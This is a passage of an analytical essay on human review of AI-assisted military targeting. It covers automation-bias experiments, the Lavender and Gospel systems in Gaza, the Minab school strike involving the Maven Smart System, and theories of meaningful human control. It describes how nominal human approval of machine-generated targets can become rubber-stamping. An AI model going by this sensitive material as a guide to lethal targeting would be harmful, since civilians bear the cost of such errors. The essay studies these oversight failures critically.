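In the last case, the developers have halved the software's error rate, but as many wrong targets get through as in the first because the reviewer so rarely finds anything wrong that she has relaxed. Kahn and colleagues cite some evidence for this effect, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software is still worth having, but a commander can't assume that halving its errors will halve the wrong strikes.

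The catch rate should also be reported alongside how often reviewers reject valid nominations. An officer who rejected every nomination would catch all 50 wrong ones but also stop 950 valid attacks, some of them on launchers about to fire. None of these figures cover omissions, such as an unlisted clinic upstairs from a valid military target.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Researchers have had limited success in helping people find a machine's errors. In a second experiment, Skitka's team tested several remedies on 144 students, using the same simulator and six wrong instructions.

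Training helped when it explained the bias itself. Students who learned that people over-rely on such aids, and how the two kinds of error happen, still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 percent), compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one.

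Adding a second person did not help either: Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve. If two reviewers each caught 60 percent of 50 wrong targets independently, only eight would get through, but the students in each pair may have relied on each other. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the analysis. Skitka's result doesn't rule this out, because that role differs from adding another busy colleague, but it is a reason to test the idea before relying on it.

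Stressing people's responsibility has a poor record of reducing over-reliance on automation. In a hiring study described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, telling people that the final decision was theirs did not reduce their over-reliance on the AI. Making airline pilots accountable for their performance also had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Policies that only name a responsible commander may therefore do little to make that commander more attentive.

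Many designers suggest asking for a human judgment before the machine gives its answer. The aircraft and drone experiments all did this, and participants in the drone study still abandoned most of their answers when the robot disagreed. None of these studies included a group that saw the machine's answer first, so they can't show whether the order helped. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which features that forced people to think more analytically reduced over-reliance. Recording the first judgment would also let a headquarters see how often its analysts defer to the machine and whether they were right to.

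General warnings about uncertainty have also worked poorly. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible, and Holbrook's robot introduced itself as fallible. The cadets did respond to a description of how much testing their adviser had undergone, but that description covered the system as a whole, not the aircraft in front of them. A score for each case might be more useful, although these experiments did not test one. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, and that designs work best when they make people verify the output independently.

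Giving people more detailed evidence looks more promising. People in the hiring study relied on the AI less blindly when they saw ratings on several factors instead of one overall score. For targeting, this would mean showing each reason for the label "launcher", with the image and date behind it.

Developers can also study which machine errors people fail to catch and remove those first. BrainFacts reports a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. They then adjusted the model to give clinicians fewer chances to make those mistakes. The researchers could do this because they knew which knees were injured. A military often can't tell whether a destroyed house was a valid target, so it has far fewer confirmed errors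 to learn from.

Omissions have been the hardest errors to reduce. About half of the students in Skitka's second experiment missed at least one event that the aid failed to announce, and no kind of training, prompt or partner significantly changed the number they missed. To find an unlisted clinic, a reviewer has to examine the building even when nothing on the screen suggests a problem, and has to keep checking this way after finding no problem with hundreds of others.

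## What did human approval consist of in Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza?

The most detailed account of people reviewing AI-assisted targets in a real war comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war in Gaza, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a suspected junior fighter and checked only that the target was a man. The Israeli military denies this and says analysts had to examine every target independently.

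The war began after Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths in the territory by February 2026, according to Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). The dispute over AI concerns two programs. The Gospel recommended buildings and other objects as targets, while Lavender ranked people (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026).

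### The Gospel and the demand for targets

The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, predates the war. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but in May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day", according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). He was counting proposed targets, and said forces attacked about half of them.

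The Israeli military said in June 2024 that the Gospel combines intelligence from different sources and directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups. It said an analyst must then investigate the suggestion independently, and an authorised officer must approve the target. For example, the program might point to a block of flats because an old report and a recent phone call both link it to a Hamas commander. The analyst would have to find out whether he still uses the building and what for.

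The quality of the suggestions depends on the examples that developers trained the program on. After the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, reported that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't. The military had discarded intelligence that analysts rejected, so the program could not learn from it.

Political leaders wanted more targets than the military had. Two days into the war, the army's chief, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it hadn't struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets, according to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites. The army said it had attacked 15,000 by 10 November, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. The total passed 22,000 by mid-December,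 according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said the Gospel helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called the system unproven at best.

Ben Daniel argues that the government wanted more destruction than the old procedures could supply, and that AI made up the difference. AI probably contributed a great deal, but the totals don't show how many targets came from the Gospel, and the military could also have found more targets by accepting less important ones. The pace alone doesn't prove that analysts were careless either. About 107 analysts working eight hours a day could have spent two hours on each of the 15,000 targets in 35 days. Outsiders need to know what the analysts did to judge the reviews, and the evidence on that is much more specific for Lavender.

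### How Lavender marked people

Abraham (2024) published the officers' accounts in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and Local Call, its Hebrew-language partner. All six had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to produce targets. The AI Incident Database (2024) has republished the investigation.

They said Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Developers gave it data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The model learned which features these people shared, looked for them in everyone else and rated almost every resident from 1 to 100. People above a threshold became potential targets.

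The officers did not list the features. But a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People who lose their homes in a war also change phones and move often. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender and the Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

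Israel had previously targeted only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to check the evidence against each man, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October, the officers said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. It had never routinely tracked the junior members, so it used Lavender to identify them. At its peak, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people.

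About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had identified 90 percent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking each person's file. The 10 percent error rate is a share of the people marked, so unlike the error rates in the earlier base-rate example, it already accounts for how rare fighters are in the population. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake.

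The real number could have been quite different. The investigation says in one place that the sample was checked for "affiliation with Hamas" and in another that it was checked for membership of Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's police and ministries, so a clerk could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. One source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the scientists had included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry in the training examples, which made the model more likely to mark civilians with similar jobs.

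### Twenty seconds

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He only had to check that the target was a man, for instance by his voice, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

This check would catch the mistake if a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. According to B., most of Lavender's errors were of the second kind. By the officers' account, the procedure no longer required anyone to look for these errors, so automation bias is not the main reason they were missed.

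Before the strike, someone still had to find the man and check for collateral damage. A tracking program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked person entered his family's home. One officer said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The investigation reports that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household, and that some bombs hit houses when the target was away because nobody had confirmed in real time that he was inside.

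Limited staffing doesn't fully explain such short reviews. Checking all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 6,200 hours, or a month of eight-hour days for 26 officers. Ten minutes might be long enough to notice that a phone had changed hands, but not to establish a man's role in Hamas. Investigating each person for four hours would take more than 600 officers a month.

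Some officers defended the short reviews. One said that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army has to accept the machine's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgment, so his concern is reasonable. But it is a reason to give the soldier a second reviewer or a fixed list of questions, and hardly a reason to ask him only whether the target is male.

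### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack.

| Point | Officers' account | Military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's function | Rated people by likely membership of an armed group | Organised intelligence about operatives |
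| Review of junior targets | Mostly a check that the target was male | Independent examination by an analyst |
| Civilian harm | Fixed limits for whole classes of target | Individual assessment for each target |
| Homes | Often the first choice of place to attack | No policy to kill tens of thousands of people at home |

The military's statement that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as Colonel Yoav. He described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said the unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He was speaking about its use in May 2021 and did not call it Lavender, but it worked much as the officers said Lavender did. He also said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", which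 agrees with the military's position on approval.

The evidence about the reviews is less conclusive. The military cites directives under which analysts "must conduct independent examinations", while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be partly accurate, because soldiers do not always follow directives. But the officers also said the army had formally dropped the requirement for junior targets, and one side must be wrong about that. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

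RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. The accounts also conflict on timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Abraham said in a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that the check of a target's sex remained the only supervision "for many, many months". The officers' accounts are therefore better evidence of what the short review involved than of how long the practice lasted or how many strikes it led to.

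### What reporters added in 2025 and 2026

Abraham said in the podcast that he normally seeks at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony. He also said The New York Times had later confirmed one of his main findings, that soldiers had permission to kill up to 20 civilians in a strike on a suspected low-ranking militant. Microsoft separately confirmed that Unit 8200 had stored a large collection of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, and cut off the unit's access. Microsoft's confirmation supports the claim of mass surveillance, but it doesn't show how officers reviewed the people software had marked.

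In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary with testimony from 24 unnamed Israeli soldiers and intelligence officers. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film builds on the earlier investigations, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*, so it is not wholly independent confirmation of them. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* notes that the interviewees discuss different subjects, from an AI system to soldiers burning homes, so the film does not have 24 witnesses for each claim. It also criticises the filmmakers for not asking the military to respond before the premiere.

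The military said it could not verify that the witnesses had served. It repeated that strikes were selected and approved "by human personnel only", according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. The officers would not dispute that a person gave the approval, but they object to how little that person had to know.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further and argue that Lavender violates the law of war. Their conclusion is strongest if the army used the ratings as the officers described, and would be much weaker if analysts built a separate case against each person.

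### The score, the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths

A wrong score can make a civilian a target. People set the threshold, which determines how many such errors a list contains. B. said commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lavender then began to mark more police officers and civil defence workers. The 90 percent result from the sample may not have held for these longer lists.

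Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two officers said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilians during the first weeks of the war. B. said it later dropped to five, which made attacks on family homes difficult, and then rose again. In strikes on some senior Hamas commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led campaign against the Islamic State, said the limit in that campaign was typically zero for a low-level commander. A fixed limit is also hard to reconcile with the rule of proportionality, because it stays the same even when an attack would achieve little.

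To separate these effects, suppose the army bombs the homes of 100 men marked as targets, ten of whom are not fighters. Each home also contains five civilians, and every bomb kills everyone inside.

| Case | Strikes | Fighters killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 90 | 510 |
| Reviewers stop all ten mistaken strikes | 90 | 90 | 450 |
| A lower threshold adds 100 men, 40 of them not fighters | 200 | 150 | 1,050 |
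| Army attacks the original 100 away from home, with one civilian nearby | 100 | 90 | 110 |

In this example, perfect review reduces civilian deaths by only about 12 percent, while attacking the men away from home reduces them by 78 percent. Better software could not have prevented most of these deaths, because the rules permitted them. The army might not find every man away from home, and the officers agreed with the military that Hamas often operated among civilians. But they said the army chose family homes largely because people were easier to locate there.

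### What the approval was worth

If the officers' account is right, a formal human approval can involve almost no judgment. Admiral Cooper's statement that humans make the final decision would have been literally true of B.'s 20-second approvals. B. could refuse a target, but he did not have to look at the evidence that might have given him a reason to. The people who accepted the sample result, set the threshold and fixed the civilian limit exercised most of the judgment. They made these decisions for thousands of people at once, and an investigation of only the officer who approved a particular strike would miss their role.

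If the military's account is right, Lavender only helped analysts find information, and trained people examined each target and weighed the harm. Their approval would then have been a substantial safeguard against mistaken identity. They would also have properly considered and accepted the expected civilian deaths in each strike, so the military could not blame the software for the scale of the killing.

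The Israeli military could do much to settle how much control analysts had by publishing how many of the people Lavender marked they rejected, and the reasons they recorded. It could do this without naming sources or targets. If analysts examined everyone independently and Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, they should have rejected thousands. These records would be far better evidence of human control than another statement that a person approved every strike.

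## How did a school in Minab pass through human review?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It was the worst known American mistake of the war, and it began with an old intelligence record that still listed the building as a military site. Nobody who handled the target before the launch corrected the record. No published evidence shows that AI chose the school on its own.

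The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are unnamed officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation and could share only part of what they knew. They describe several missed chances to prevent the strike and no single catastrophic decision.

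### A base that became a school

The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had separate entrances by early 2016. Bloomberg reports that this work appears to have been finished by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also operated openly, so an analyst could have identified it without secret intelligence.

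At least one American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies targeting information. It is not public whether anyone else read the remarks, or whether they identified the building as a school or only described new walls.

The database entry therefore stayed the same. According to a New York Times report summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026), officers at US Central Command (Centcom) created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. If so, the missiles probably hit the building the officers had chosen, and a more accurate weapon would have made no difference.

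### The list for the first day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand left less time to finalise targets. Staff had previously needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted an operation's aims. With the Maven Smart System, they did much of this work in several minutes.

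Staff entered the Minab site in Maven as a potential target while it was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. It is unclear whether an algorithm or a person made that recommendation. Albergotti compares Maven to a food delivery app that suggests dishes, because the software recommends sites and people choose among them. If an algorithm did rank the Minab site highly, it may only have matched the label "Revolutionary Guard" with the commanders' priorities. In that case, the algorithm would have helped select the school but would not have been the source of the false belief that the building was military.

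Analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally take part in the steps that follow. The Pentagon has not published which of them examined the Minab file, what they saw or how long they spent on it. But the wrong classification could have undermined most of their checks. A lawyer who is asked about a Revolutionary Guard naval facility will probably advise that it is a lawful target. Checking the coordinates against the no-strike list helps only if the school is on the list. Staff who estimate civilian harm would count people in nearby houses but might assume that everyone inside the target was military. A ship's crew launching a cruise missile can't see the building.

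Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag old information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target, though the officials said it was unclear why. This belief is dangerous when many people review a target, because each can assume that the software has already checked the age of the record. It went beyond ordinary automation bias, because some people apparently trusted Maven to do a check that it may never have done.

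### The reviewers who were not asked

Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Congress had directed the Pentagon in a 2019 law to reduce civilian casualties, and the Pentagon had built up teams of these specialists under President Biden after the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. The teams help commanders plan attacks, check that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists that include schools, according to Michigan Public (2026). They can also recommend a smaller weapon or report how many civilians live nearby.

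Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of this work. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten to one. The Economist, as relayed by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, reported in March that Centcom's team still had a third of its former staff, and that the heaviest losses were among planners and people inside strike cells, who warn when conditions around a target have changed.

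The cuts only partly explain why nobody from these teams looked at Minab. The officials said there was also a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such a review had become routine but was never mandatory, so planners who were short of time could easily skip it without breaking a rule or asking for an exception.

### The morning of the strike

The American Prospect's *Negligence in Action* (2026) reports that air strikes on Iran began at 9:45 on a Saturday morning, a school day there. By ten o'clock, school staff were reportedly asking parents to collect their children. A missile hit the school a little less than an hour later, and many families arrived to find it destroyed.

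The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships, and no other country in the war is known to use it. Bloomberg counts two missiles that hit the building and its grounds, while Just Security describes three strikes. Either number suggests that the attack was aimed at the school, rather than a stray hit from an attack on the base.

The number of dead varies by source. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. In March, the journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian regime had confirmed a toll (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). That objection is weaker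 now, because the monitoring group Airwars has spent months recording the names and ages of the dead (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Because the counts of 156 and 157 are so close, a total near them is more likely than the higher early figures.

Zand also said the school served children of Revolutionary Guard sailors and accused Iran of using them as human shields. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the school may still have had links to the Guard's navy. But sailors' children are civilians, and their parents' service doesn't make their school a military target.

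### Palantir's reply

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand tools such as Maven differently from what the contracts provide.

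The published evidence supports Palantir on the narrow question of whether Maven malfunctioned. Nobody has reported that Maven changed the coordinates, mislabelled the school from an image or ignored a warning in its data. But software can work as designed and still give users a false idea of what it has checked. Palantir has employees inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the system running, and they might have been able to correct the staff's expectations. It is not publicly known whether any of them knew what the staff expected.

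After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looks for facts that would rule the target out, and flags contradictions that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers.

It is uncertain whether the function would have saved the school. If it had access to the analyst's 2019 remarks or recent satellite images, it could have found that they conflicted with the database. If it had searched only the main database, it might have found several entries that all described a naval facility because they were equally old. The new function could also make overconfidence worse, because staff who wrongly believed that Maven checked for old intelligence now have more reason to believe it and may look less carefully themselves.

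### An investigation without a published report

The officials said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. A preliminary review reached the same conclusion by early March, and Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. Admiral Brad Cooper ordered the investigation as head of Centcom, the command that carried out the strike.

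The Pentagon apparently left a separate intelligence review unfinished. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays a CNN report that analysts finished two phases of the damage assessment within a week, confirming that American forces had hit the school. The Pentagon never authorised the third phase, meant to establish the causes. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually does this work, and it would have had to examine its own outdated data.

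In September, officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation's report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site relaying The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

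The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not begin until the investigation ended, and a Pentagon official said in October that it was ongoing. Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

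The secrecy also makes it impossible to tell how unusual Minab was. In May, Cooper told senators that his command had one active investigation into civilian casualties among more than 13,600 strikes, according to The Contrarian's *Civilian Deaths Still Shadow Precision Warfare*. When senators pointed to published evidence of damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, Cooper replied that the military had "no way" to corroborate those reports and acknowledged that it had not investigated them. Because the military did not investigate those incidents, the fact that it had only one active investigation is not evidence of a low error rate.

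### The UN finding and the American response

On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission investigates abuses and preserves evidence but is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission reached the same conclusion about an attack on a sports centre in Lamerd. Centcom had said in March that its forces carried out no strikes in Lamerd on the day of that attack.

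The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises this as a finding that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The mission concluded that American forces meant to hit the building, which does not mean they knew it was full of children. According to a passage quoted in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission found no evidence of military use at the school and said that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence.

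The finding of recklessness depends on what the people who approved the strike knew, which is hard to establish from outside. Commanders may not have read an analyst's remarks in a disconnected system. But a commander who approves hundreds of targets from old records should expect some of the records to be wrong, and the duty to take precautions requires doing what is feasible to find those errors.

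Ynetnews also reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead said that staff chose the site as a naval facility. Both accounts could be true if a recent report about the commander seemed to confirm the old record. In that case, someone had a new reason to look at the building shortly before the strike. The Pentagon's report could resolve the discrepancy.

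The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN findings, and Shalev writes that the mission sent Washington three letters and got no reply. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "The United States does not target civilians". The official was denying intent, which the mission did not need to prove. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. In May, Cooper told Congress that his inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but in July Trump said he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

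### Which single change would have stopped the strike?

Officials and critics blame bad data, haste, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. All of these probably contributed, but fixing some would have helped more than fixing others.

Correcting the database would almost certainly have prevented the strike, because staff would have had no reason to enter a school as a naval target. Connecting the two systems might not have been enough, because someone would still have had to read the 2019 remarks, work out that the building was now a school, and reclassify it or add it to the no-strike list.

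Checking a recent picture of the building would probably have caught the mistake too. Comparing a new satellite image with a public map for ten minutes per target would have taken about 167 hours for the first day's 1,000 targets, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts, which is a small effort for a military planning a war. The check might still have failed, because a person who expects a base can mistake a football pitch for a soldiers' sports ground, much as analysts in Kabul mistook water containers for explosives. The dividing wall, separate entrance and play markings would have been harder to mistake for parts of a base.

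More time alone would probably not have been enough to catch the error. The record had been wrong for years before there was any time pressure, and a reviewer who spent an extra hour reading the same file would have found the same classification. Extra time would have helped if staff had used it to look for new evidence. If planners had any doubt, they could also have postponed the strike on a fixed target like this one to the second day, with little military disadvantage.

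The civilian-harm team would have had a good chance of catching the mistake if it had reviewed the site, because its work includes mapping schools and other civilian places. Bloomberg is more cautious, calling it unclear whether such checks would have raised questions about Minab. Restoring the team's staff would not have guaranteed a review. Centcom would still have had to ask for the team's help, and even the full team might have had to choose which sites to examine. At half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take ten people 50 hours each, or one person about three months of working days.

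The effect of relying less on AI is the hardest to judge. Telling staff plainly that Maven did not check the age of its data might have prompted someone to check it themselves, but a warning is weaker than a required check. A chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, according to Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, so banning chatbots would probably have changed nothing.

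Without Maven, the staff would have worked more slowly but still from the wrong record. The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, long before Maven, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have revealed the error did not contain the embassy's new address.

Kevin Baker, in a Guardian essay reposted by the activist group Palestina Komitee, agrees that people failed to update a database, but argues that others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". He may be right, because a slower staff would probably have prepared fewer targets for the first day and might have left Minab off the list. But the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority, so a shorter list could easily still have included the school.

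## What does meaningful human control require in practice?

Meaningful human control requires that the person who approves a strike can discover when a target is wrong and stop the attack. To do this, she needs date-stamped evidence from more than one source, enough time, an accurate idea of what the software does not check, and the freedom to refuse. Investigators also need a record of what she saw. A military can measure all of this, but neither the United States nor Israel has published the results for its wartime strikes.

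### Where the term came from

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 the concept was a central theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

The term spread quickly, partly because countries could support it without agreeing on what it meant. Liu and Xu find broad support for the ideal, but no universally accepted definition and significant disagreement about how to apply it. The United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous, although its own phrase in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is hardly more precise. The UN's group of experts has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command*.

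The word "meaningful" excludes control in name only. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why requiring only an operator "in the kill chain" is too loose a test. The operator may have little time and know little beyond what the system shows her, and the way the system presents information may bias her. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person doesn't make that person effective, particularly if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. The Israeli officers who described 20-second reviews were in the kill chain in this loose sense.

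### Tracking and tracing

The most influential theory comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They thought policymakers and designers lacked a detailed account of meaningful human control, and based one on "guidance control", an idea from the free will debate. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. A driver who would brake for a child has guidance control over the car, but a driver having a seizure doesn't, because no reason would change what his foot does.

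From this they derived two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study that applies the theory to software for medical decisions. Tracing requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it, and who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

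In the earlier example, an analyst believes that the enemy stores missile parts in a car workshop. Suppose a clinic opens upstairs, which is a strong reason to cancel or change the attack. The staff and their software track this reason if the clinic changes the recommendation, triggers a warning or leads an analyst to ask a question. They fail to track it if the software ranks weapons only by flight time and fuel and the no-strike list is three months old, because the officer would then see the same screen with or without the clinic. Developers can test for this by entering the file with and without the clinic and comparing what reaches the officer.

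A system can also track the wrong reasons. *Many roads lead to Rome* points out that designers have to establish whose moral reasons count, and which ones. One Israeli officer said the army lowered Lavender's threshold on days when commanders were short of targets. That process responded closely to commanders' demand for targets but poorly to the reasons for protecting civilians.

Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent. A developer may know the software never checks the age of a record, but she has never seen the workshop's file. The officer knows she will have to answer for the strike but assumes the software has checked the record's age. The person who understands the software's limits is then not the person responsible for the strike, so the strike does not trace back properly to either of them. Something similar seems to have happened at Minab, where some staff expected Maven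 to flag old information.

Under this theory, an officer can approve every strike without having meaningful control, and a commander could in principle have meaningful control over a weapon that attacks without a further order. But the theory does little to help a headquarters decide how many minutes or sources are enough. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy than a specific, actionable theory.

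### Rival views of who should have control

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that control is spread throughout planning and command, and that the debate concentrated too much on the person who releases the weapon. A pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud on coordinates that other people chose days before. The pilot can refuse to release it but knows little about the target, while planners, lawyers and commanders have together exercised a good deal of control.

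This accurately describes deliberate targeting, but it can make a weak process look strong. Many people worked on the Minab target, and apparently none of them checked whether the building was still military. Spreading control across a headquarters works only if each check is assigned to a specific person who knows that nobody else is doing it.

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that "control" implies machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. Western armies already prefer mission command, in which a leader sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates work out how to achieve that outcome. A commander could direct capable machines in much the same way.

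The idea suits decisions that cover thousands of targets at once, such as setting a detection threshold or a limit on expected civilian deaths, but it is much less convincing as a substitute for examining the target. A lieutenant sent to destroy the workshop can notice the clinic, realise that his general would not want it hit, and face a court martial if he ignores it. Software may miss the clinic and cannot be put on trial. Even Hepworth and colleagues classify several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. They also cite Australian doctrine, under which trust depends on competence at the assigned task. For software, this would mean test results for that task, so a detector that did well in the desert would have to be tested again before anyone trusted it in the jungle.

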